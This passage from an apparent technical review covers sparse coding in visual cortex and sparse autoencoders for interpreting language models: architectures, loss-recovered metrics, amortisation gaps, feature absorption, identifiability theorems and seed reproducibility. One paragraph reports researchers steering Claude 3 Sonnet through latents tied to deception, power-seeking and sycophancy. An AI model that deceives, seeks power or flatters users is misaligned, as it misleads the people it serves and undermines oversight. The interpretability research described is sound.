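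Another difficulty was biological. The inference step maps naturally onto a circuit: Dᵀx is input from the eye, −DᵀDz is interaction between neurons, and soft thresholding resembles a firing threshold. But the rule for learning D does not. With wᵢ as the input weights of unit i, it changes them in proportion to

zᵢ(x − Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ).

The sum runs over every active unit, so updating a synapse would require information about the activity and weights of distant neurons. Zylberberg and colleagues replaced the sum with zᵢwᵢ, which depends only on the unit itself. The two rules are identical when unit i is the only one active, and they agree approximately, averaged over many images, when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. Sparseness therefore lets the network learn a shared dictionary from local information.

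Their network combined this rule with versions of Földiák's rules for inhibition and thresholds. Its 1,536 spiking units made it six times overcomplete for patches of 256 pixels, and it represented each patch with about 75 spikes. Training on natural images produced receptive fields that included small unoriented spots, oriented wavelets and elongated edge detectors. The lengths and widths of these fields covered the whole range of the macaque V1 fields used for comparison, but those were only the 116 of 250 that a standard formula could fit. Covering the range is also a weaker result than reproducing how common each shape is.

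Such models still simplify the anatomy. Lian, Meffin and colleagues (2018) write in *A biologically plausible neural model of visual pathways based on efficient coding* that some earlier models broke Dale's law, under which learning cannot turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one. They designed their own two-layer model to follow this law and use local learning.

Better evidence comes from phenomena that the models were not built to explain. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three sparse coding models on input that imitated six kinds of abnormal visual experience in young animals. In every case, the models' receptive fields changed much as the animals' had. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, found that competition between atoms reproduced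 many ways in which stimuli outside a neuron's receptive field alter its response. Hunt and colleagues' three models performed about equally well, so the results support the general principle of sparse coding more than any particular circuit.

### Objections and rival explanations

One objection is that V1 activity in young ferrets becomes less sparse with experience, whereas learning a sparse code might be expected to make it sparser. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) showed that activity in some sparse coding models also becomes less sparse during learning. This can happen when a model's activity starts out sparser than its eventual target. The ferret results therefore do not rule out sparse coding, but the theory also makes no firm prediction about whether sparseness should increase or decrease during learning.

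Other theories produce similar receptive fields. Olshausen and Field expected that making the outputs statistically independent would give much the same result as making them sparse. Predictive coding, in which neurons signal the difference between input and expectation, also yields realistic fields. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) builds on a theory that derives idealised fields from general principles, without training images. It presents this approach as compatible with sparse coding, since the two explain receptive fields at different levels. Because several theories predict localised, oriented fields, such fields alone cannot show which objective the cortex follows, if any. The 1996 model also did not account for direction selectivity or for the strongly nonlinear responses of later visual areas.

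A more basic problem is that the penalty, a sum of |zᵢ| over atoms, treats the atoms as if they occurred independently, but edges in natural scenes continue into other edges. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten, Olshausen and colleagues (2026) added a term proportional to zᵀMz, where the learned matrix M describes which atoms tend to occur together. After training on natural images, M contained excitatory connections between units whose preferred edges lay along a common line, much as horizontal connections in V1 link neurons with similar orientation preferences. The new model removed noise from images far better than an otherwise identical one with M set to zero, which filled noisy regions with edges that were not there.

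Researchers have found that stimulating one V1 neuron while an animal views a high-contrast pattern suppresses nearby neurons, most strongly when the pattern matches the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation. Yun and colleagues use the extended model to predict that with a faint or noisy pattern, the same stimulation should instead excite neurons further along the preferred line, and that a pattern at right angles to that line should abolish the effect. The standard model does not predict direct excitation between neurons whose receptive fields are far apart, because only units with overlapping atoms interact directly in that model.

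## Sparse autoencoders on network activations

In the sparse coding model of vision, x was an image and the entries of z stood for the activity of neurons, so physiologists could compare the learned atoms with recorded cells. Interpretability researchers use the same equation, but x holds the activations of an artificial network's units and z holds the unknown factors behind them. Each entry of z corresponds only to a direction in the network's activity space, so researchers have no second recording to compare the code with. They have to test each latent by looking at when it is active and what happens when they change it.

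### From word vectors to transformers

Klindt and colleagues trace sparse codes for language models' vectors back to word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector based on the words it tends to appear with. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues compared a non-negative sparse code for such vectors with singular value decomposition. The two predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but the sparse code was much easier to interpret. In a test of spotting an intruder among words that belonged to the same latent, precision was 46% with singular value decomposition and 92% with the sparse code.

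In 2018, Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings, in which an ambiguous word has a single vector for all its meanings. To test whether the sparse code separated these meanings, they described each one with a set of related words and asked people to pick a word's true meanings from a list that included false ones. In a transformer, however, a word's vector depends on its context. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to all the layers of the transformer BERT at once and found latents that seemed to detect repeated patterns in the text.

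Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 post from an AI company, describes tests of a simpler method on artificial activity vectors built from known directions. There were twice as many directions as dimensions, some were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. A small network trained to reconstruct these vectors through a sparse code recovered the directions almost completely, for sparsity penalties that differed by nearly a factor of ten and for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size. If the penalty was too small, the network reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong directions, so accurate reconstruction does not show that a method has found the true features. Results from a small language model looked different from the artificial ones, and the researchers left open whether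 they had found its features.

In 2023, Huben and colleagues and a team at the AI company Anthropic independently reported interpretable latents in trained language models.

### The architecture

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the code and the reconstruction x̂ in one pass:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder matrix W has one row per latent, b holds one bias per latent, and ReLU is the rectifier that sets negative values to zero. The constant vector c plays the role that the mean plays in PCA. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together by gradient descent to minimise the average of

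‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ.

The columns of D usually have length one, for the same reason as in sparse coding. W does not have to equal Dᵀ, so the direction used to detect a feature can differ from the direction used to reconstruct it, as in demixed PCA.

In the Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for preferring this design to the classical algorithms. They wanted to train on billions of activity vectors, and they worried that an iterative search might be "too strong" and find features that the language model itself cannot access. An encoder with one matrix and a rectifier is about as powerful as the perceptron layers inside the model. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, consider this limit too restrictive, because a transformer's activity is the product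 of many attention and perceptron layers.

Some latents stop responding to any input. Because they are always zero, they receive no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive them. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of these dead latents to match activity vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

The penalty λΣzᵢ also shrinks every active entry, as it does in sparse coding. Barez and colleagues describe several versions that avoid this shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps the k largest entries of Wx + b. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and leaves any entry above it at full size. The table applies each rule to an input with Wx = (1, 0.3, 0.1).

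| Version | Rule in this example | Code |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Add a bias of −0.2, then set negative entries to zero | (0.8, 0.1, 0) |
| TopK | Keep the largest entry (k = 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | Keep entries above a threshold of 0.2 | (1, 0.3, 0) |

TopK is the easiest to tune because the researcher sets the number of active latents directly, but every input gets the same number, however simple or complicated the input is. Batch TopK relaxes this by keeping the largest entries across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU needs more tuning, and its training has to use an approximate gradient because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the code unchanged. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has produced the most accurate reconstructions for a given sparsity, but that such gains do not reliably make the latents more useful.

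### Reconstruction, sparsity and loss recovered

λ or k controls the trade-off between the share of variance that the reconstruction explains and the average number of active latents per input, often called L0. Neither number measures whether the language model would still perform well if the reconstruction replaced its original activations, and explained variance predicts this poorly.

Researchers therefore run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. They compare this loss with the loss of the intact model and with the loss when x is replaced by zeros:

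loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_intact).

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 7.0 with the activations set to zero. The loss recovered is 4.8/5.0, or 96%. If zeros had raised the loss only to 3.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 80%, even though it raises the model's perplexity by 22% in both cases. A high percentage can therefore result from how much damage the zeros do. Replacing a whole residual stream with zeros destroys everything the model has computed so far, so scores there tend to overstate the reconstruction's quality.

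A sparse autoencoder can recover most of the loss even when its reconstruction error is large. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an ordinary TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of the language model Qwen2.5-3B. The error was on average 49% as long as the activity vector, so the squared error was roughly a quarter of the vector's squared length, but the reconstruction recovered 98% of the loss. At one layer of a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, loss recovered was negative, because replacing the activity with its reconstruction damaged predictions more than replacing it with zeros.

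The autoencoder's reconstruction error, x − x̂, is called the residual or the error term (distinct from the residual stream). A network's activations contain no measurement noise, so the whole residual is part of what later layers receive and may use. Some of it lies along active atoms whose strengths the penalty has shrunk. The rest can include features too weak to pass the threshold, features too rare for the autoencoder to have learned an atom for them, and structure that a sparse sum of directions does not describe well.

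A researcher can test one latent without disturbing the rest by leaving the residual in place. Changing latent i from zᵢ to z′ᵢ then means replacing x with x + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ. This isolates the latent's effect, but a successful test doesn't show how much of the computation the dictionary has missed.

### A one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train language models that would need no decomposition. They forced activations to be sparse, in some models so sparse that only one unit could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the units were still polysemantic, because a polysemantic unit can give a lower loss and training then favours it. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts A's token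 perfectly but has to split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

They therefore decomposed a finished model instead, a transformer with one attention module and one perceptron layer of 512 units, trained on 100 billion tokens. They collected 8 billion activity vectors from the perceptron layer and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never activated in 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups from their ratings.

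#### One latent in detail

One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated this latent. The share was 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest. No single unit was similarly selective for Arabic script. The unit whose activity correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of languages other than English, and at least 27 units contributed noticeably to the latent's direction.

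The latent also affected the output as expected. When the researchers set it to zero, the model predicted Arabic text less well, and when they held it at its maximum, the model generated text that matched the interpretation. The autoencoder was trained only on the activity vectors, not on the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence for the interpretation. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first transformer's latent.

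The researchers chose this latent, along with others for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 text, because a computer can easily check whether a text belongs to each category. These latents are not typical, and a separate rating covered the others.

#### How they rated interpretability

Many units seem to have a single meaning if one inspects only the examples that activate them most. To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues divided each latent's or unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them. One author then scored the samples without knowing whether they came from a latent or a unit. The score reflected how confident the rater was in the explanation, how well the examples fitted it, how specific it was, and whether it fitted the tokens that the latent or unit made more likely. In total, the rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and units.

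The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for units, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The explanations fitted weaker activations less well, which could mean that many latents point slightly away from the best direction.

Ratings from a single team member are limited evidence, but automated tests on more latents also ranked them above units. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or unit from examples, then used only the explanation to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for units. Claude also used the explanations to predict whether a latent or unit would make a given token more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for units, where chance is 50%.

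Some of this interpretability could come from the text rather than from anything the model had learned. As a control, the researchers shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained a new autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file", and looked interpretable. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts, and the researchers could not explain them. A latent that only identifies a token is therefore weaker evidence about a model's computation than a latent for a broader category.

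The main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss. The largest one, with 131,072 latents and the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of increasingly rare features, so each further improvement in loss would take more latents than the last. In a one-layer model, each latent affects the output almost linearly, which makes its effects unusually easy to trace.

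### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a commercial model by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model because it has fewer dimensions than the perceptron layers and because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

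Training at this scale takes a lot of computation, so the researchers first measured how the training loss depended on the number of latents and the number of training steps. The lowest loss for a given amount of computation followed an approximate power law, which let them choose the settings for larger runs in advance. They trained three autoencoders.

| Latents | Dead latents | Latents still in use |
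|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The massive activations common in language models can make this percentage overstate the quality of the reconstruction. Most latents in the largest dictionary were dead, but it still had over four times as many live latents as the next largest.

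Many latents each responded to one idea in different forms. One was active for both text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge and photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to a concept in several languages, or to both code with a security flaw and discussions of such flaws. To check such interpretations, the researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well a latent's description fitted each piece of text that activated the latent. They closely checked four latents this way, choosing ones that seemed easy to interpret.

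Templeton and colleagues also steered the model by setting latents to artificial values, and the outputs changed in ways that matched the interpretations. This worked for latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. As with other interventions, this shows that the directions can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally uses them in the same way. The researchers also caution that a latent for lying may reflect only that the model contains information about lies, not that it can lie or is lying.

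### What one-pass inference misses

A classical algorithm searches for the best code for each activity vector, whereas an SAE produces one immediately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, in which the encoder is trained once and then encodes each new input quickly, though its codes may be worse than the best ones the dictionary allows. This difference in quality is called the amortisation gap.

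The three atoms at 120 degrees show how it arises. Let x = d₁ + d₂ and λ = 0.2. The objective is the same as in sparse coding. By symmetry, the best code has the form (a, a, 0). It leaves a residual of (1 − a)x, and since x has length one, the objective is ½(1 − a)² + 0.4a. This is smallest at a = 0.6, so the optimal code is (0.6, 0.6, 0).

An encoder with W = Dᵀ and a bias of −0.2 for every latent computes the dot products of x with the atoms, which are ½, ½ and −1, and outputs the code (0.3, 0.3, 0). It activates the right latents, but at half their optimal strengths. When d₁ occurs alone, the same encoder gives 0.8, which is optimal. When d₂ also occurs, it cancels half of d₁'s dot product because it points partly against d₁, and the encoder cannot correct for this. The encoder's output is the first step of the iterative algorithm with a step size of one. Further steps would raise both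 nonzero entries to 0.45, then 0.525, converging to 0.6.

Choosing other weights does not help. Suppose the first latent should be 0.8 for d₁ alone and 0.6 when d₂ or d₃ is also present. Its weight vector w must then satisfy w·d₂ = w·d₃ = −0.2. Because the three atoms sum to zero, w·d₁ must be 0.4, so the bias must also be 0.4. But then the latent equals 0.2 when only d₂ is present, although it should be zero.

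Atoms that point in similar directions cause the opposite error. With the overlapping atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) from the previous section, sparse coding used only the first atom for the input (1, 0). For the same input, the tied encoder gives activations of 0.8 and 0.6, which suggests that both features are present.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that if a layer has more features than dimensions and two or more can occur together, no encoder consisting of a linear step and a fixed nonlinearity can recover every code, even when a sparse search could. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao, Olshausen and colleagues (2026) proved a related result about probabilities. They use the example of wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, so what the wet grass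 implies depends on other evidence. A latent computed from one fixed weighted sum of the input cannot make this adjustment in general. Their proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders but not TopK ones, which keep only the k largest activations, so each latent's output depends on the others.

#### How large the gap is

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They matched each learned latent to a true feature and used the average correlation as the score. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and an iterative search scored higher still. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding beat the standard autoencoder by more than 10%. Running an iterative search on the autoencoder's dictionary improved the score only a little,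 which suggests that this dictionary was worse than the one sparse coding learned.

They then compared three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2, each with 16,896 latents. GPT-4o wrote explanations of 500 latents per method, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which examples would activate the latent. The median score was about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and iterative sparse coding, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. Better inference therefore did not reliably produce more interpretable latents. The researchers suspect that they had not trained the iterative version well, and they cannot explain the hidden layer's large advantage.

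Mendoza-Smith kept the autoencoders' dictionaries fixed but replaced their encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit. Unusually, each atom had only a few nonzero entries. With seven nonzero entries per atom, loss recovered rose from 83% to 90% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 61% to 73% in Llama-3.2-1B. With 102, the gains were only 1.4 and 4 percentage points. The gains were below one point in small dictionaries of ordinary atoms, but those dictionaries had fewer atoms than dimensions, so this result does not show how large the gap is in the wide dictionaries researchers normally use. Matching pursuit was also about 140 times slower than the encoder, at 13,000 tokens per second compared with 1.8 million.

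Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. With the true dictionary, an iterative search recovered the features almost perfectly. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, the same search recovered them less accurately, because many atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning found better atoms in small problems but also failed when the number of features was large.

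These results are consistent with each other if the encoder's errors distort the atoms during training. The codes determine how the atoms change, so an error in a feature's estimated strength can move its atom in the wrong direction, and searching for better codes after training doesn't correct the atom. Vafaii and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with a procedure that refines the code over several steps, and adjusted the learning rule so that atoms for rare features are updated faster.

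The comparison used dictionaries of 524,288 latents, trained on 50 million tokens at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. On 113 classification tasks that tested how well a single latent could identify a concept, the new iterative method was 78.9% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same amount of data. Its lead was larger, 0.827 to 0.748, on a test of whether changing one attribute leaves others unchanged. But another iterative method scored below the one-pass autoencoders on both tests, so iteration alone is not enough. The new method also needs more computation per token.

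### The method in late 2026

SAEs are now a standard tool for exploring what a model represents. Researchers have published ready-made dictionaries for several open models, including Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, its successor for Gemma 3, and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. Most comparisons between SAE versions come from these two families, and the rankings depend on the measure. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues advise treating a dictionary as one workable approximation of the activity, not as a list of the model's true features. They consider supervised methods such as linear probes more direct when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. Dictionary learning is more useful for finding out which concepts to look for.

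Transcoders and crosscoders extend sparse autoencoders beyond the activity at a single point in a model. A transcoder uses a sparse code to predict a perceptron layer's output from its input, so its latents describe what the layer computes. A crosscoder uses one sparse code to reconstruct the activity of several layers, or of two different models, so researchers can follow a feature across them.

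Reconstruction errors matter more when more of the model is replaced. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on an 18-layer transformer in which researchers replaced the outputs of all the perceptron layers with reconstructions from transcoders that span several layers. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back at every layer and keep the original attention patterns. The altered model then matches the original exactly, but some of its activity has no interpretation.

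## How the sparsity objective shapes the features it finds

A sparse autoencoder can also mislead researchers about the activity it does reconstruct, because some properties of the learned dictionary come from the requirement that codes be sparse rather than from the network. Mathematical results show which dictionaries this requirement favours, and control experiments show how much of a result would appear even if the network had learned nothing.

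### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Suppose every activity vector equals Dz, where D is a dictionary of m atoms and each code z has at most k nonzero entries. A different dictionary might fit the same vectors equally well. D is identifiable if every such dictionary differs from it only in trivial ways, such as reordering the atoms or doubling an atom and halving its coefficients.

Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that this holds, given enough varied data, if no two different codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same activity vector. This "spark condition" means that any 2k atoms are linearly independent. The three atoms at 120 degrees satisfy it for k = 1, because no two of them lie on one line. They fail it for k = 2, because the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both give −d₃.

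The proof is short when k = 1, and the data need to include each atom only once. Suppose a second dictionary of m atoms also represents each of these m vectors with a single atom. Every true atom is then a multiple of one of the new atoms. Two true atoms cannot be multiples of the same new atom, because they would then lie on one line, which the spark condition rules out. The new dictionary therefore contains the same atoms, possibly reordered and rescaled. For larger k, one version of the theorem uses k + 1 random codes for every possible set of k atoms, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ vectors for 10 atoms out of 1,000. That many are sufficient, but the theorem does not show that they are necessary.

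The theorem came from a question in theoretical neuroscience about how one brain area might send a sparse code to another through relatively few projecting neurons. If the compressed signal satisfies the spark condition, the receiving area can recover the original code by learning its own sparse dictionary, without knowing how the signal was compressed. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this by using a random matrix to compress patches of natural images to half their size. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-like atoms.

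In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) worked out when a trained classifier provides such a compressed signal. In their model, the labels depend on sparse hidden variables through a matrix that satisfies the spark condition. If the network has enough dimensions, then at the optimum the part of its activity that affects the classification is a linear function of the hidden variables, and a sparse method can recover them. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, so a list of directions is the wrong description. In simulations with enough dimensions, dictionary learning recovered the variables with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one was active at a time, and noticeably less well when more were active. A supervised sparse method recovered them almost perfectly in every case, so the information was present in the activity. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge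 that real data may have no true sparse variables to recover.

Hillar and Sommer compared only dictionaries of the same size, but *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) allowed the size to vary. It proved that if every combination of k features occurs with enough variety, any smaller well-behaved dictionary that describes the activity exactly must use at least twice as many atoms for some inputs. The paper compares this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, they would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so they might as well have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

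These theorems limit how many atoms a code can use, whereas *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses training that minimises only reconstruction error. Under an approximation that treats features one at a time, an autoencoder with more latents than there are features can reach zero error without matching any true feature. Training can also get stuck when a perfect solution exists. For example, suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one latent responds to both and always outputs (½, ½), and a second latent is dead. Small changes to the weights then do not reduce the error. This helps explain why resetting dead latents improves training. The paper's own remedy is to tie some latents to known feature directions.

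Even when the true features satisfy the conditions for uniqueness, an autoencoder may not find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Earlier tests on artificial data had better results, but typically used only about twice as many directions as dimensions, compared with 32 times as many here.

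### Why general features split

Features in language are often hierarchical. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" feature never occurs without a "dog" feature. Suppose the network represents "dog" along (1, 0) and "labrador" along (0, 1), each with strength 1. A text about a labrador then produces the activity vector (1, 1). A dictionary with one atom for each feature needs the code (1, 1), which has an L1 penalty of 2. A single merged atom, (1, 1)/√2, reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, so its L1 penalty is only about 1.41.

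A dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 therefore scores better on the objective. If half the dogs are labradors, the average sparsity penalty per dog falls from 1.5 to 1.21, and the reconstruction is still perfect. But the first latent is now inactive for labradors, so it appears to represent "dog" but actually represents "dog, but not labrador". Researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on the word "short", which has its own latent. An absorbed latent is an unreliable detector of its apparent concept. One way to detect absorption is to train a linear probe for the concept and look for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the latent does not.

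The same pressure toward sparsity splits features when the dictionary has more atoms. A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for geometry and topology and none for mathematics in general. Splitting can be helpful, as when a latent for the word "bank" splits into one for investment banks and another for river banks. But the lack of a general latent in the larger dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

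The merger works only because labradors are always dogs. If (0, 1) also occurred alone, reconstructing it from the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 would require a negative coefficient, which most SAEs do not allow.

### A condition on optimal dictionaries

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, turned this reasoning into a general condition that every optimal solution must meet under the L1 penalty. For two latents, take all the inputs where the first is zero. For each one, calculate how far the second latent is from its overall mean, as a fraction of that mean:

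r = (z₂ − mean of z₂) / (mean of z₂).

If the second latent is sometimes zero, then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of r, where θ is the angle between the two atoms. In other words, while one latent is off, the other must still vary by at least an amount that depends on the angle between their atoms.

Two independent latents easily satisfy the condition. If the second is active on 10% of inputs with strength 1, its mean is 0.1 and r is either −1 or 9, a range that includes every possible value of −cos θ. "Dog" and "labrador" do not satisfy it, because "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so r is always −1 in those cases. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, meaning the two atoms are identical. Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by replacing the hierarchy with latents that are never active together. For larger sets of latents, the condition applies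 to all the angles at once.

Features that the dictionary leaves in the reconstruction error can also make an atom's direction slightly wrong. If the dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" atom has to tilt towards the "labrador" feature, even if the network represents the two features at right angles.

Dorrell's analysis also explains why some latents come in pairs with opposite directions. Sun and colleagues found these antipodal pairs in 2025, in autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 2. The latents were active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and the pairs disappeared when the code could contain negative entries. In the simplest case, the data vary along one line, and the autoencoder's constant vector settles at the median. If the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum and one atom is enough. Otherwise the variable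 takes values on both sides of the median, and a non-negative code needs two atoms with opposite directions to represent that one variable.

This objective sets no natural limit on the size of the dictionary. Even when two features are independent and occur together only occasionally, giving their combination its own atom lowers the sparsity penalty for those occurrences, from 2 to 1.41 as in the earlier comparison. With unlimited atoms, one optimal solution has an atom for every direction in which data points lie from the constant vector, except for points too close to it to be worth encoding. Latents would therefore keep splitting as the dictionary grew, even if the network used a small, fixed set of features.

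To see whether real autoencoders meet the condition, Dorrell tested one trained on a middle layer of GPT-2. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs, no pair violated the condition on text like the training data or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active so widely that it was on whenever a latent for words meaning "as" or "like" was, which recreated a hierarchy. Violations also became more common as the autoencoder was applied to layers further from the one it was trained on. Passing the test shows that training came close to an optimum of the objective, but not that the latents match the network's features. Failing it is an easily computed warning that a dictionary does not suit new data. The condition is necessary but not sufficient,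 and it assumes ideal codes, which a one-pass encoder only approximates.

### Do general features return?

Peng and colleagues predict a different effect of dictionary size. Their theory limits the number of active atoms instead of penalizing the strength of each one. If the limit is high enough, using both "dog" and "labrador" adds no penalty, and merged atoms just take up space in the dictionary. Small dictionaries should then recover the most common features, larger ones should add rarer features, and a general feature that splits at a medium size should reappear as the dictionary grows further.

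The study tested this on two embedding models, which convert texts into vectors, using autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in every larger dictionary. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the autoencoders recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes. But some general features faded at medium sizes and returned at larger ones.

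These findings are evidence that widening a dictionary does not always make its features more fine-grained. They do not refute Dorrell's result, which concerns a different penalty. Both analyses imply that the method's settings help determine whether a dictionary contains a general feature, so failing to find one at a single dictionary size and sparsity is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

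### How the encoder limits what an autoencoder can find

The features found also depend on assumptions built into the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activity space in which each latent is active, called its receptive field by analogy with neurons. A latent can isolate a concept only if its receptive field can match the shape formed by the concept's activity vectors.

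| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Handles concepts without flat boundaries | Handles concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | A set of pyramids, which separate vectors by angle | Partly | No |

Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A flat boundary can't separate the middle one from both of the others, so a single ReLU latent can't isolate it. Separating them by angle doesn't work either, because they all point the same way. TopK is also limited by its fixed number of active latents, which is the same for a concept that varies in one dimension as for one that varies in ten.

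Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. They also built an encoder called SpaDE to handle both kinds of concept, and it found some concepts that the other encoders had missed. Different encoders can therefore find different concepts, even when they reconstruct equally well. Periodic concepts such as days of the week, which language models can represent on a circle, are another difficult case.

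### Agreement between random seeds

If a dictionary describes the network, retraining the autoencoder from different random weights should give much the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

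By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 131,072 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of each one's latents had no match in any of the others. The shared fraction was lower with more latents or more active latents per input, and higher with longer training. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared ones, such as a latent for country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, also had accurate explanations. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents.

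Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared. They counted any latent in another run whose decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. They repeated the measurement for other types of autoencoder with similar sparsity:

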